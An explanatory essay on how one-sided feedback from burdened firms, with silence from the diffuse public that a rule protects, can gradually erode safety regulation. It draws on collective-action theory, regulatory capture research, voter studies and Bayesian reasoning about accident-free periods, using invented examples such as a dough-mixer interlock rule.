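# One-sided feedback to regulators and the gradual erosion of safety rules

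## What is the complaint asymmetry, and how can a safety rule erode?

A complaint asymmetry exists when those who pay for a safety rule tell the regulator about its costs, but those it protects don't report its benefits. The first group is mostly companies that have to comply (burdened firms). The second is usually a large, scattered public, each of whom gains a little safety without knowing it (diffuse beneficiaries). Regulators revise rules partly in response to what they hear, so hearing regularly about costs but not benefits could lead them to weaken a rule in small steps over many years, even though nobody decided that people should be less safe. This slow weakening is called erosion. Political scientists who study industry's influence on government and doctors who study prevention have described parts of the process. Whether erosion happens often and whether it leaves rules too weak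 are separate questions.

### A year at an invented agency

Suppose a national workplace safety agency requires every commercial dough mixer to have an interlock, a switch that stops the blades when someone lifts the lid. The rule covers 20,000 machines and costs bakeries about £150 per machine a year in parts and lost time, or £3 million altogether. Since it took effect, the number of workers badly injured by mixers has fallen from about 30 a year to about six.

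In an ordinary year the agency gets about ninety letters about the rule. Most come from bakeries and are about money, such as the price of a replacement switch or the minutes a baker loses at each restart. In March the bakers' trade association meets the agency, bringing two members and a consultant's spreadsheet. In the autumn the agency consults on its whole rulebook, and the association and three equipment makers answer the question about mixers. The agency also gets six injury reports, and an official could easily take each one as a sign that the interlock doesn't work.

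The 24 bakers who would have lost fingers this year without the rule don't write to the agency, because none of them knows she is one of the 24. The agency itself gets that number only by comparing injury totals before and after the rule, and a sceptic can argue that newer machines explain the drop. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, points out that most other people sensibly stay uninformed, because keeping up with a rule takes more time than it's worth to them.

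Some of the ninety letters are useful, though. One bakery reports that flour dust keeps tripping the switch, so the night shift has taped it down. From this complaint about cost, the agency learns of a safety failure it might otherwise have missed for years. Another bakery points out that the rule covers five-litre countertop mixers, whose motors stall against a wooden spoon. If that is right, the agency could exempt those machines without reducing safety.

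### What a regulator can and cannot hear

A feedback channel is any route by which a regulator learns how a rule is working, such as complaints, consultations, meetings, incident reports, inspections, or research. Most agencies have several. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, described some of its channels in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance. The agency collects crash reports from manufacturers and operators, reads complaints from vehicle owners, and checks police and media reports. All of these sources cover things that happened, so a driver whose car braked in time to avoid a crash has nothing to report.

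Prevented harm is an injury or loss that would have occurred without the rule, so it leaves no victim and no record. Medicine has the same problem. *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (Fineberg, 2013) lists the invisibility of success among the obstacles to preventing disease, along with the weak emotional pull of "statistical lives", which are lives saved on average without anyone knowing whose. "We count what occurs, not what does not," Fineberg, a physician, told an audience at Johns Hopkins, according to The Epidemiology Monitor (2014).

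Statistics can sometimes be used to measure the harm a rule prevents. *Regulations in the Real World*, by Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours strong rules, credits a 1970s standard with cutting a lung disease of textile workers by 97 per cent. Such figures are possible when the harm was common enough to count before the rule, but the benefit of preventing rare disasters is harder to measure. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US officials justify a new air safety rule largely by pointing to past deaths it would have prevented, and they value each life they expect to save at about $6.4 million. After more than a decade without an accident at a major US airline, the aviation regulator had so few deaths to count that it could barely justify a long-awaited rule on fatigue.

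A regulator can err by being too lax, which permits something that does net harm, or too strict, which forbids or delays something that would do net good. Dropping the interlock from large mixers would probably be too lax, while requiring it on countertop machines would be too strict. The victims of strictness can be just as hard to see. A text in the record of the US Senate Judiciary Committee argues that expensive rules against small risks raise prices and lower wages, which leaves people, poorer households first, with less to spend on protecting themselves against larger risks. Sometimes the loud complaints are for stricter rules. In 1993, frightened New York parents pressed for the removal of asbestos from schools, though *Invisible Risks, Emotional Choices* (Rosenbaum, 2014) puts the cancer risk at about a third of a child's chance of being struck by lightning.

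### Six ways to weaken a rule

Repeal is the obvious way to weaken a rule, and there are at least five others. For the mixer rule they might look like this:

- Repeal: the agency withdraws the interlock requirement.
- Delay: bakeries get two more years to fit the switch, and later another two.
- Narrower scope: the agency exempts bakeries with fewer than ten staff.
- Weaker enforcement: inspectors who used to check mixers every year now come every fifth year.
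- Cuts to reporting: a bakery need report an injury only if the worker spends a night in hospital.
- Failure to update: manufacturers bring out mixers that open at the side, and the rule still covers only lids.

Real cases are harder to interpret. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for its automatic emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers. The agency gave a technical reason in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*: in preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Drivers will still have automatic braking in the meantime, since 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, an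 insurers' research institute. The proposal would delay the stricter performance standard. This time, someone also spoke for the public the rule protects. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the move "an unnecessary delay". So the proposal would weaken the rule for two years, but it is poor evidence that complaints misled anyone.

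Narrowing a rule's scope can be sensible. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*), and a pedal does little in a car that nobody drives. It might help a passenger who urgently wants the car to stop, but a regulator would have to ask someone other than the manufacturer about that. Agencies can also narrow protection by redrawing jurisdictions. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) cites two federal banking regulators that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that federal rules displaced state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss also count an agency's feeble use of its existing powers as another form of weakening, which leaves the text of the rule unchanged.

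Cuts to reporting matter because they reduce the information available for the next decision. In 2025 NHTSA trimmed its order requiring crash reports on automated cars so that manufacturers could, in its chief counsel's words, spend less time on "unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). The estimated paperwork fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, partly because of better estimates and more practised staff, and partly because firms no longer file some reports, including many on minor collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA defends the change by saying that, in its experience of thousands of reports, fender-benders are less likely to yield anything it can act on. In 2026 it also declined to add near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because this would increase the burden on industry. In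 the same notice, however, it refused a request to stop collecting reports on driver-assistance systems, as those reports had informed numerous investigations.

Failure to update a rule is the slowest form of erosion, and it requires no action by any official. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, issued most of its limits on chemicals in workplace air shortly after 1970 and has not changed them since. A trade-press report, ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), puts the unrevised share at 95 per cent. Since 1970 the agency has issued full new standards with exposure limits for only 16 substances. But it calls many of the old limits inadequate and publishes stricter ones beside them for employers to consider. Many large companies have adopted internal limits that go further than the law. The regulator's ignorance therefore doesn't explain why the old limits remain in force, and one-sided feedback can't be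 the whole explanation of erosion.

### Honest and still misinformed

A complaint asymmetry can do damage without any bribery. The officials at the invented agency can be diligent and fair, read all ninety letters, and still end up with a wrong picture of the mixer rule, because the letters are accurate but leave out 24 people.

This also separates the idea from regulatory capture, meaning policy that goes against the public interest because the regulated industry influenced it. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens rules "corrosive capture", and they set a demanding standard for any claim of capture. Whoever makes the claim should give an account of the public interest that critics could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. A baker who writes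 in about the price of a switch falls far short of that standard. The two conditions can occur together, since a trade association that knows the agency hears nothing about a rule's benefits may take advantage of that.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, describes a more closely related idea. Sunstein (2021), in *Interest-Group Theories of Regulation*, argues that what almost always matters is whether regulators believe a rule will do good, so scholars should ask where those beliefs come from. He rejects economists' old view that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. In an article for ProMarket, an economics site, he uses "epistemic capture" for cases in which nobody pressures the regulator, but the regulator's beliefs are false or only part of the truth. A complaint asymmetry would be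 one cause of epistemic capture.

Reducing contact with industry might not solve the problem. Reiss (2012) recounts in *The Benefits of Capture* that consumer advocates around Ralph Nader once faulted the US drug regulator for trying to educate firms about compliance instead of punishing them. Reiss thinks the word "capture" hides what agencies gain from working closely with companies. In the invented example, the agency learned about the taped-down switches from a firm with a grievance.

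A rule may start out far too strict, and ten years of complaints may bring it to roughly the right level of strictness, so a complaint asymmetry does not imply that regulation in general is too weak.

### Three claims to test

The thesis that one-sided feedback wears safety rules down combines three claims, and a person could accept the earlier ones and reject the last:

1. Regulators hear more about the burdens of safety rules than about their benefits.
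2. This imbalance changes what regulators do.
3. The changes add up to less safety than a fully informed regulator would choose.

Researchers can check what regulators hear by counting who writes, who gets a meeting and what they ask for. The results will not always match the bakery story. NHTSA's notice on crash reports drew fourteen comments, including four from one man and only one from the main carmakers' association. Others came from two state transport departments, the insurers' institute and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. Most comments supported keeping the reporting order, and many of the proposed changes would have required more reporting. The agency rejected those changes, largely because of the burden. US paperwork law required it to estimate that burden in hours, but it gave no comparable figure for what near-miss reports might reveal. So an imbalance can arise within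 an agency's own procedures even when the comments it receives are fairly balanced.

Officials know that firms complain and can allow for it, so the imbalance can exist without changing decisions. In Sunstein's account, the US government required rear-view cameras in new cars in 2014 despite strenuous opposition from carmakers and a projected cost of more than $600 million a year. Congress had called for the rule in an act named after a small child killed by a reversing car, so in that case the harm had an identifiable victim and family. Neither this case nor a weakened rule that pleases industry is enough to show whether the imbalance affects decisions. It is more useful to compare similar decisions on which regulators received different feedback.

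The claim about safety is the hardest to test because it needs an estimate of prevented harm that doesn't depend on the same one-sided feedback. Suppose each mixer injury costs £200,000, counting pain as well as lost wages. The interlock then prevents £4.8 million of harm a year for £3 million, and the agency should keep it. An agency that could see only half of the prevented injuries would put the benefit at £2.4 million and wrongly drop the rule. But if each injury cost £100,000, the full benefit would be £2.4 million, and dropping the rule would be correct however poor the agency's information. A test must also count the cases where rules were tightened, since harm that does happen is visible and can lead to stricter rules. After mishaps with self-driving cars, the same US administration that was easing other vehicle rules began work on new safety requirements for how such cars behave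 on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

In a critique of capture theories, Ramanna (2021) warns that researchers cannot empirically identify corrosive capture when it works through a culture shared by firms and officials. There is a similar doubt about using a fully informed regulator as a benchmark, since no such regulator exists to compare with real ones. Changes to single rules are easier to assess. If independent injury counts exist from before and after a change, researchers can estimate its effect on injuries and compare that with the savings.

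## Why do burdened firms speak up while the people a rule protects stay silent?

Economists usually explain the difference by what each side stands to gain from speaking. Olson (1965) gave the classic version in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that people with a shared interest won't necessarily act on it, although many social scientists had assumed they would, much as one person acts on a private interest. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member does best by leaving the work to others, which economists call free riding. Olson concluded that self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it.

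### Two pounds against two million

Suppose a rule makes ten chemical firms fit filters to their chimneys, which costs each firm £2 million a year. The filters spare 20 million residents an average of £2 of expected harm. The rule prevents £40 million of harm for £20 million, so it is worth having. But each firm has a million times as much at stake as each resident.

If a £50,000 consultant's report would raise the chance of repeal by five percentage points, a firm that commissions it can expect to gain five per cent of £2 million, or £100,000, in the first year alone. The firm therefore pays for the report even if the other nine contribute nothing. A resident who spends an hour on a letter gives up more than £2 worth of time. Even if she were certain that her letter would save the rule, she would lose more than she gained by writing it, although the letter would be worth £40 million to the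 residents as a whole.

The residents could match the firms if each gave 5p, which would raise £1 million, enough for twenty such reports. But someone would have to collect the money, and asking each person would cost more than they gave.

The firms have a free-rider problem too. The report is worth £1 million to all ten together, but a firm acting alone would never pay more than £100,000 for it. Olson expected small groups to provide some of what benefits them, but less than would be best for the group as a whole, with the larger members contributing more than their share.

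He also explained why some large groups do lobby, with what he called the by-product theory. As Econlib, an economics reference site, summarises it, an organisation sells its members something and spends the surplus on lobbying. A trade association that sells training courses already has an office, a mailing list and an income when a rule on filters comes up. People who live downwind of a chimney have no particular reason to subscribe to the same organisation.

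### From pressure groups to regulators

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this reasoning to government agencies. He took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than scattered consumers, and concluded that the producers will usually get their way (ProMarket, 2021). *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Most of Stigler's examples are favours to industry. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, and the aviation board had not allowed a new trunk airline since 1938. Stigler thought that an informed public would reject the oil quotas in a direct vote. But voting on every such question would take people far too much time, so they leave it to representatives with wide discretion.

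Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where more of the roads had a good surface, which Stigler attributed to the public's interest in protecting its roads from damage. So a diffuse interest had some influence in his own data, at least for four-wheel trucks, though the road-surface estimate for six-wheel trucks is too imprecise to tell. The railways were also lobbying for a stricter rule, because it restricted their competitors.

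Safety rules that cost an industry money don't fit Stigler's theory well. He accepted that some regulation is plainly onerous, such as the special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but called such cases exceptional. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in a chapter on the article, point out that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture," although it is now closely associated with the term.

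In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) formalized Stigler's argument mathematically and reached a less absolute conclusion. The more a winning group takes, the more opposition it provokes and the more it must spend to quiet that opposition. The opposition and spending limit both how much the group can gain and how large it can usefully be. This suggests that firms subject to the chimney rule would be more likely to get a weaker filter standard than a repeal, because repeal might provoke the residents to object.

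The firms may not all want the same thing either. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman now stresses that rules which do good on balance can still hurt small firms more than large ones. His examples are the tests the US drug regulator requires for new medicines and the banking rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed or were sold. The largest of the ten chemical firms might be content to install a filter that the smallest can't afford.

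The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted all these cases in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He asked whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or on many, and whether its benefits go to a few or to many. That gives four kinds of politics:

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics, such as a law on the bargaining rights of unions | Entrepreneurial politics, such as limits on car exhaust |
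| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics, such as licences that keep out new airlines | Majoritarian politics, such as a state pension |

Stigler's oil quotas are client politics. The chimney rule is entrepreneurial politics, which Wilson named after the "policy entrepreneur" he thought such a policy needs, someone who speaks for beneficiaries who aren't speaking for themselves. Wilson specified that he meant costs and benefits as people perceive them. This matters a lot for safety rules, because hardly anyone perceives the benefit.

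### Twenty people who never find out

The £2 in the example is an average, which obscures a second reason for the silence. Suppose the filters prevent 20 deaths a year, and analysts value each prevented death at £2 million. Each of the 20 million residents then has a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, worth £2. But without the filters, 20 people would have died that year and the other residents would have lost nothing. Each of those 20 has £2 million at stake, as much as a chemical firm does, so by Olson's reasoning they should organise nearly as well as a group of ten.

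The 20 stay silent because none of them knows she is one of the 20, just as the 24 bakers whom the mixer rule spared don't know they were spared. A person who gets a £2 subsidy may not bother to defend it, but she could look it up. Collective action theory generally assumes that people know what they stand to gain, but they can't know this when the gain is a prevented harm.

If the agency repealed the rule, twenty people a year would die. If doctors could trace the deaths to the chimneys, the families would have a grievance and would be few enough to find each other. The family of the child whose death led to the American rear-view camera rule was in that position. A rule that works therefore tends to have fewer vocal defenders than it would have after its repeal. Even after a repeal, there may be no identifiable victims if the harm is a cancer that appears decades later and has many possible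 causes.

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished a particular person's death from a "statistical" one. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation, and expected strangers to send money for her. He expected hardly any of them to respond to news that, without a sales tax, hospitals would get slightly worse and a few more patients would die. Schelling wanted to know how a government should value small reductions in risk, and suggested finding out what they are worth to the people who would receive them. Regulators' figures for the value of a prevented death largely derive from that approach.

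Psychologists have since tested whether people care more about an identified victim. Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked for donations to house a needy family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen the family than when it had yet to choose, although in neither case did they learn which family it was. In a better-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people $5 for filling in a survey and then showed them an appeal for food aid in Africa. Those who read about one girl, Rokia, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) found no such difference when they repeated that experiment with about a thousand people. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had found a very small average effect.

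So the preference for identified victims may be weaker than its reputation suggests, but the 20 residents would stay silent even if people cared equally about named and unnamed victims.

### Too much to read

Some people do want to speak for a rule that protects them but may be unable to keep up with what other parties submit. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She uses "information capture" to mean that a party gains control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technicality of its submissions.

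Wagner argues that American law encourages companies to submit excessively long comments. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and a court can send a rule back if the agency ignored a significant point. A company that leaves an argument out of its comments may lose the chance to raise it in court. Companies therefore have good reason to include everything, and they lose little by writing at length. The agency has no good way to refuse the excess.

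Each extra page that firms file adds to the time everyone else needs to take part. Suppose the ten firms file 3,000 pages on the chimney rule. At 30 pages an hour, a reader needs 100 hours to read them before she can start writing a reply. The firms' engineers wrote much of the material and can check the rest. A health charity with one part-time scientist will probably pick another issue, and the agency will then settle the details with whoever is still taking part.

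Olson's theory explains why so few beneficiaries come forward, and Wagner's explains why some of those who do drop out. It is less clear what an agency should do about either problem. A submission may be long because the subject is hard, and the agency needs much of what the firms know, as the bakery's letter about taped-down switches showed. Counts of participants can show that a proceeding was one-sided, but it is harder to show that the length of the file was the cause.

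### Do voters make up for the silence?

A resident who would never write to an agency may still vote, and a politician could in principle win her vote by protecting her. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested something close to this. They used data on federal disaster spending and presidential votes in US counties from 1988 to 2004 to see whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before the election. The spending included both relief, paid out after a disaster, and preparedness, such as flood control. The analysis compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote share.

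Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government's spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

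Healy and Malhotra also estimated what voters were giving up. Each dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by about $7 over the next election cycle, and by about $15 when they included later years. These figures are rough. The standard error they report implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single cycle, all of it above the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects, which may have been more urgent than future ones.

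Healy and Malhotra offer one possible explanation, which is that voters can't see prevented harm, since nobody can observe what a flood would have done without the levee. But they couldn't test this, and voters may instead have been responding to direct payments. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Relief that the government spent on communities, for example to clear debris, won no votes, even though its effects were visible. So perhaps voters would ignore most collective spending, whether it came before a disaster or after. In a later summary for Good Authority, a political science site, Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

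A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 per cent of the city's residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there put flood protection first. The surveys asked different questions, so the real drop was probably smaller.

Two theoretical models show that voters can produce this pattern without being foolish. In Fox and Van Weelden (2015), *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, the public can't observe a policymaker's ability or actions, so it judges him by results. If a crisis is rare enough, a policymaker who wants to keep his job neglects prevention and works on whatever pleases the public when there is no crisis, which for a once-a-century flood is 99 years in 100.

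In Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for them, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. Voters in this model don't know politicians' motives, so they can take a large prevention budget as a sign of bad ones. Publicity for prevention work should help if the problem is that voters can't see it, but it could backfire if they see the spending and distrust it.

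The main contrary evidence comes from Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), whose *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 (a weighted but non-random sample) and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents' preference for prevention hardly changed after they heard arguments for both sides. They did not find the danger of corruption an especially good reason to favour relief, which counts somewhat against Gailmard and Patty's explanation.

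The survey also described an imaginary governor who was seeking re-election and had either raised disaster spending or left it alone. Respondents learned that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending still helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

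People may say one thing in a survey and do another, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. They found twelve. Eleven were referendums that legislatures had put to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82 per cent of them, against 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. That is nine of the eleven, where the usual rate would predict about eight, so the comparison shows at most that voters don't treat prevention worse than other causes. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a university summary of the research, overstates the evidence when it reports that Americans act on these opinions by voting for candidates who favour prevention, because the study's candidates were imaginary and referendums don't have candidates.

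These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. In the survey, the researchers told everyone what the governor had done. In a real county, few people hear about a flood-control grant, whereas relief arrives as a cheque soon after a disaster that was on the news. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. But according to Gilens and colleagues' account of the study, state legislators believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

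An agency that interpreted the residents' silence about chimney filters as indifference could easily be making the same mistake as the legislators. But the comparison is limited because these studies concern public money, while a safety rule makes a private firm pay, and voters may notice neither the cost nor the benefit. A person can also favour prevention in general but think, perhaps rightly, that a particular filter is a waste of money.

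### Why protective laws pass anyway

Compact groups sometimes lose in the US Congress, and any theory of silent beneficiaries has to account for that. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and the Clean Air Act of 1970 both imposed large costs on carmakers for the benefit of a scattered public, and the Senate passed its version of the clean air bill by 73 votes to none. Congress also created OSHA, the workplace safety agency, in December 1970, months before Stigler's article appeared.

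Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, offered one answer in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In his model, how hard each side pushes depends on what it stands to gain or lose. A policy that destroys more value than it creates is at a disadvantage, because its losers have more reason to fight than its winners. Repeal of the chimney rule would cost the residents £40 million and save the firms £20 million. If both sides were equally good at turning their stakes into pressure, the residents should win. Roughly speaking, the firms could win only if they were more than twice as effective for each pound at stake.

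They may well be, given the million-to-one gap between one firm and one resident. Becker allowed for this, since in his model a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its opponents. A greater difficulty is that the residents don't know they have £40 million at stake. Becker's argument seems more convincing for costs that people can see, such as a rise in the price of fuel, than for harm that never happens.

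Some organisations do see it, however. Suppose an insurer covers a million of the residents against the harm that the filters prevent. It has £2 million a year at stake, as much as any of the firms, at least until it adjusts its premiums. It can also watch its total claims rise or fall, which no single resident can do. The American insurers' institute that commented on NHTSA's crash reports belongs to an industry with this kind of stake. The company that makes the filters would also speak up for the rule, though the agency might reasonably discount what it says.

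Wilson's answer was the policy entrepreneur, who uses a scandal or a crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. The car safety act is the standard example. Ralph Nader, then a little-known lawyer, had published a book attacking the safety of American cars, and General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. In March 1966 the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing, and the act became law that September. An entrepreneur avoids Olson's problem because the campaign brings him personal rewards, such as a reputation, votes or the satisfaction of acting on a conviction.

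Ordinary supporters may not be basing their decision on the £2 either. Olson wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious organisations, whose members often want to help other people. Many safety campaigns are at least partly like this, and movements such as environmentalism have kept large memberships for decades. But public attention to a scandal fades, and campaigners have many rules to watch. The ten firms pay for their filters every year and can keep writing to the agency about the cost.

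## How does one-sided feedback turn into gradual erosion?

After a safety rule has worked for some years, the officials in charge of it hear regular complaints about its cost and see no accidents. If they take the lack of accidents as a sign that the rule is stricter than it needs to be, they may loosen it a little. If there is still no accident, the change looks safe, and the next request becomes easier to grant. Whether this reasoning goes wrong depends partly on how strong the evidence of safety from an accident-free period is.

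### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose a regulator of chemical stores believes that, under its strict rule, the chance of a serious accident is 2 per cent a year. It relaxes the rule. The firms claim that the relaxed rule is just as safe, while some engineers warn that the yearly risk is now 10 per cent. The regulator considers the two views equally likely, and then ten years pass without an accident.

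If the firms are right, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82 per cent. If the engineers are right, it is 35 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, divides the first figure by the sum of the two. So the regulator should raise its confidence in the firms' view from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. It would need 35 quiet years in total to reach 95 per cent.

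The regulator's confidence that the firms are right can be as high as 70 per cent and still be too low to justify the relaxation. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 2 per cent and a 30 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent, the regulator should expect a risk of about 4.4 per cent. If an accident costs £1 billion, the 2.4 percentage points above the lower estimate cost £24 million a year on average. If the relaxation saves the firms only £15 million a year, the regulator should bring back the strict rule.

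Some statisticians, preferring not to start from a prior belief, ask how high the yearly risk of an accident could be before the chance of ten quiet years fell to one in twenty. The answer is about 26 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent standard a quiet decade rules out only risks higher than that. A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit after n trials without an accident at about 3 divided by n. For ten trials it gives 30 per cent, which is a little high because the rule works best for large numbers of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for doctors, recommends that every surgeon learn the rule, which it credits to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon whose first 30 operations had no complications can rule out only complication rates above about 10 per cent.

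A period without accidents is much more informative when there were many chances for one to happen. If an airline with a million flights a year has no accidents for ten years, that is ten million trials, which puts the upper limit on its accident rate at about three per ten million flights, as long as conditions stayed the same. A regulator of a few chemical stores has far fewer trials to learn from.

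The upper limit is also a poor basis for a decision. If the regulator put 26 per cent into its cost calculation, it would expect £260 million of harm a year and would keep almost any rule, including a useless one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can backfire in this way. They advise analysts instead to form a candid prior belief from everything they know. The regulator could draw on laboratory tests of valves and other countries' accident records.

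When there are no accidents to learn from, a regulator's conclusions depend heavily on its prior beliefs, which one-sided feedback can shape. If years of meetings with firms had already made the regulator 80 per cent confident in the firms' view, the same ten quiet years would raise its confidence to 90 per cent. A regulator that had talked mostly to the worried engineers, and started at 20 per cent, would end at 37 per cent.

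### A model with ten safeguards

Erosion usually takes more than one step. In a simple model of how the steps could add up, an agency starts with ten safeguards and a 1 per cent yearly risk of a serious accident. Every January it drops one safeguard, which multiplies the risk by 1.3.

| Year | Safeguards left | Risk in that year | Chance of no accident so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.3% | 99% |
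| 4 | 6 | 2.9% | 92% |
| 7 | 3 | 6.3% | 79% |
| 10 | 0 | 13.8% | 56% |

The agency has a 56 per cent chance of removing everything and finishing the tenth year without an accident, although by then the yearly risk is almost 14 times what it was at the start. More than half of the decade's risk falls in the last three years, and the agency is likely to see nothing wrong before then.

The agency would learn little even from the whole decade. If the safeguards had all been useless and the risk had stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten quiet years would have been 90 per cent. An agency that initially thought it equally likely that all the safeguards were useless or that each one mattered would end the decade only 62 per cent confident that they were useless.

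Now suppose that an accident shocks the agency into restoring all ten safeguards, and it then starts dropping them again. An accident happens about every 13 years on average, compared with every 100 years if the agency had kept all ten in place, and the agency spends more than a third of its time with no safeguards. The economist Joshua Aizenman describes a similar cycle in bank regulation, in which a long calm leads to complacency, then weak regulation, then a crisis. He calls it a paradox that demand for a regulator's services falls as its performance improves, and argues that this happens partly because avoided crises, like prevented injuries, go unseen.

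The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. With a multiplier of 1.1 instead of 1.3, the agency gets through the decade without an accident 84 per cent of the time, but it also raises the risk much less, to only 2.6 per cent. Another assumption is that every safeguard does some good. If five of the ten were useless and the agency dropped only those, it would save the firms money without reducing safety, but an agency that judged only by accidents wouldn't know when to stop.

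The least realistic assumption is that the agency drops a safeguard every year regardless of what it learns. Several older theories try to explain why a real agency might behave roughly like this.

### Ageing agencies and fading attention

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave an early account in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought American regulatory commissions, such as the one Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, went through a life cycle. A long public campaign leads to a law and a new commission, which is zealous at first but inexperienced. Then the public and Congress lose interest. The commission, left alone with the industry, learns to avoid conflict, and in old age it mainly protects the firms it regulates.

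Unlike the ten-safeguard model, Bernstein's theory accounts for changes in the agency itself. Its staff come to depend on the industry for information and for a quiet life, so they might become less willing to enforce a rule even if nobody proposed to weaken it. But it is hard to say when an agency is old, and the theory doesn't easily explain agencies that stay vigorous or recover. Weingast (1978) tested it against rival theories using Congress's funding of several agencies. The budgets showed the influence of groups other than producers, in a pattern that he thought ruled out Bernstein's life cycle, though he called the results tentative.

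In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in how the public responds to a problem. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is briefly confident that the government can solve the problem. People gradually learn how much a solution would cost and what they would have to give up for it. Some get discouraged or bored, others avoid thinking about the problem, and a newer issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention.

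In Downs's account, the public can lose interest without any lobbying, even when people know the benefits of a remedy, because they find out what they would have to give up for it. Millions of people dislike smog, for example, but they also like driving. A regulator that hears less from the public ten years after a scandal may therefore be hearing a real change of mind.

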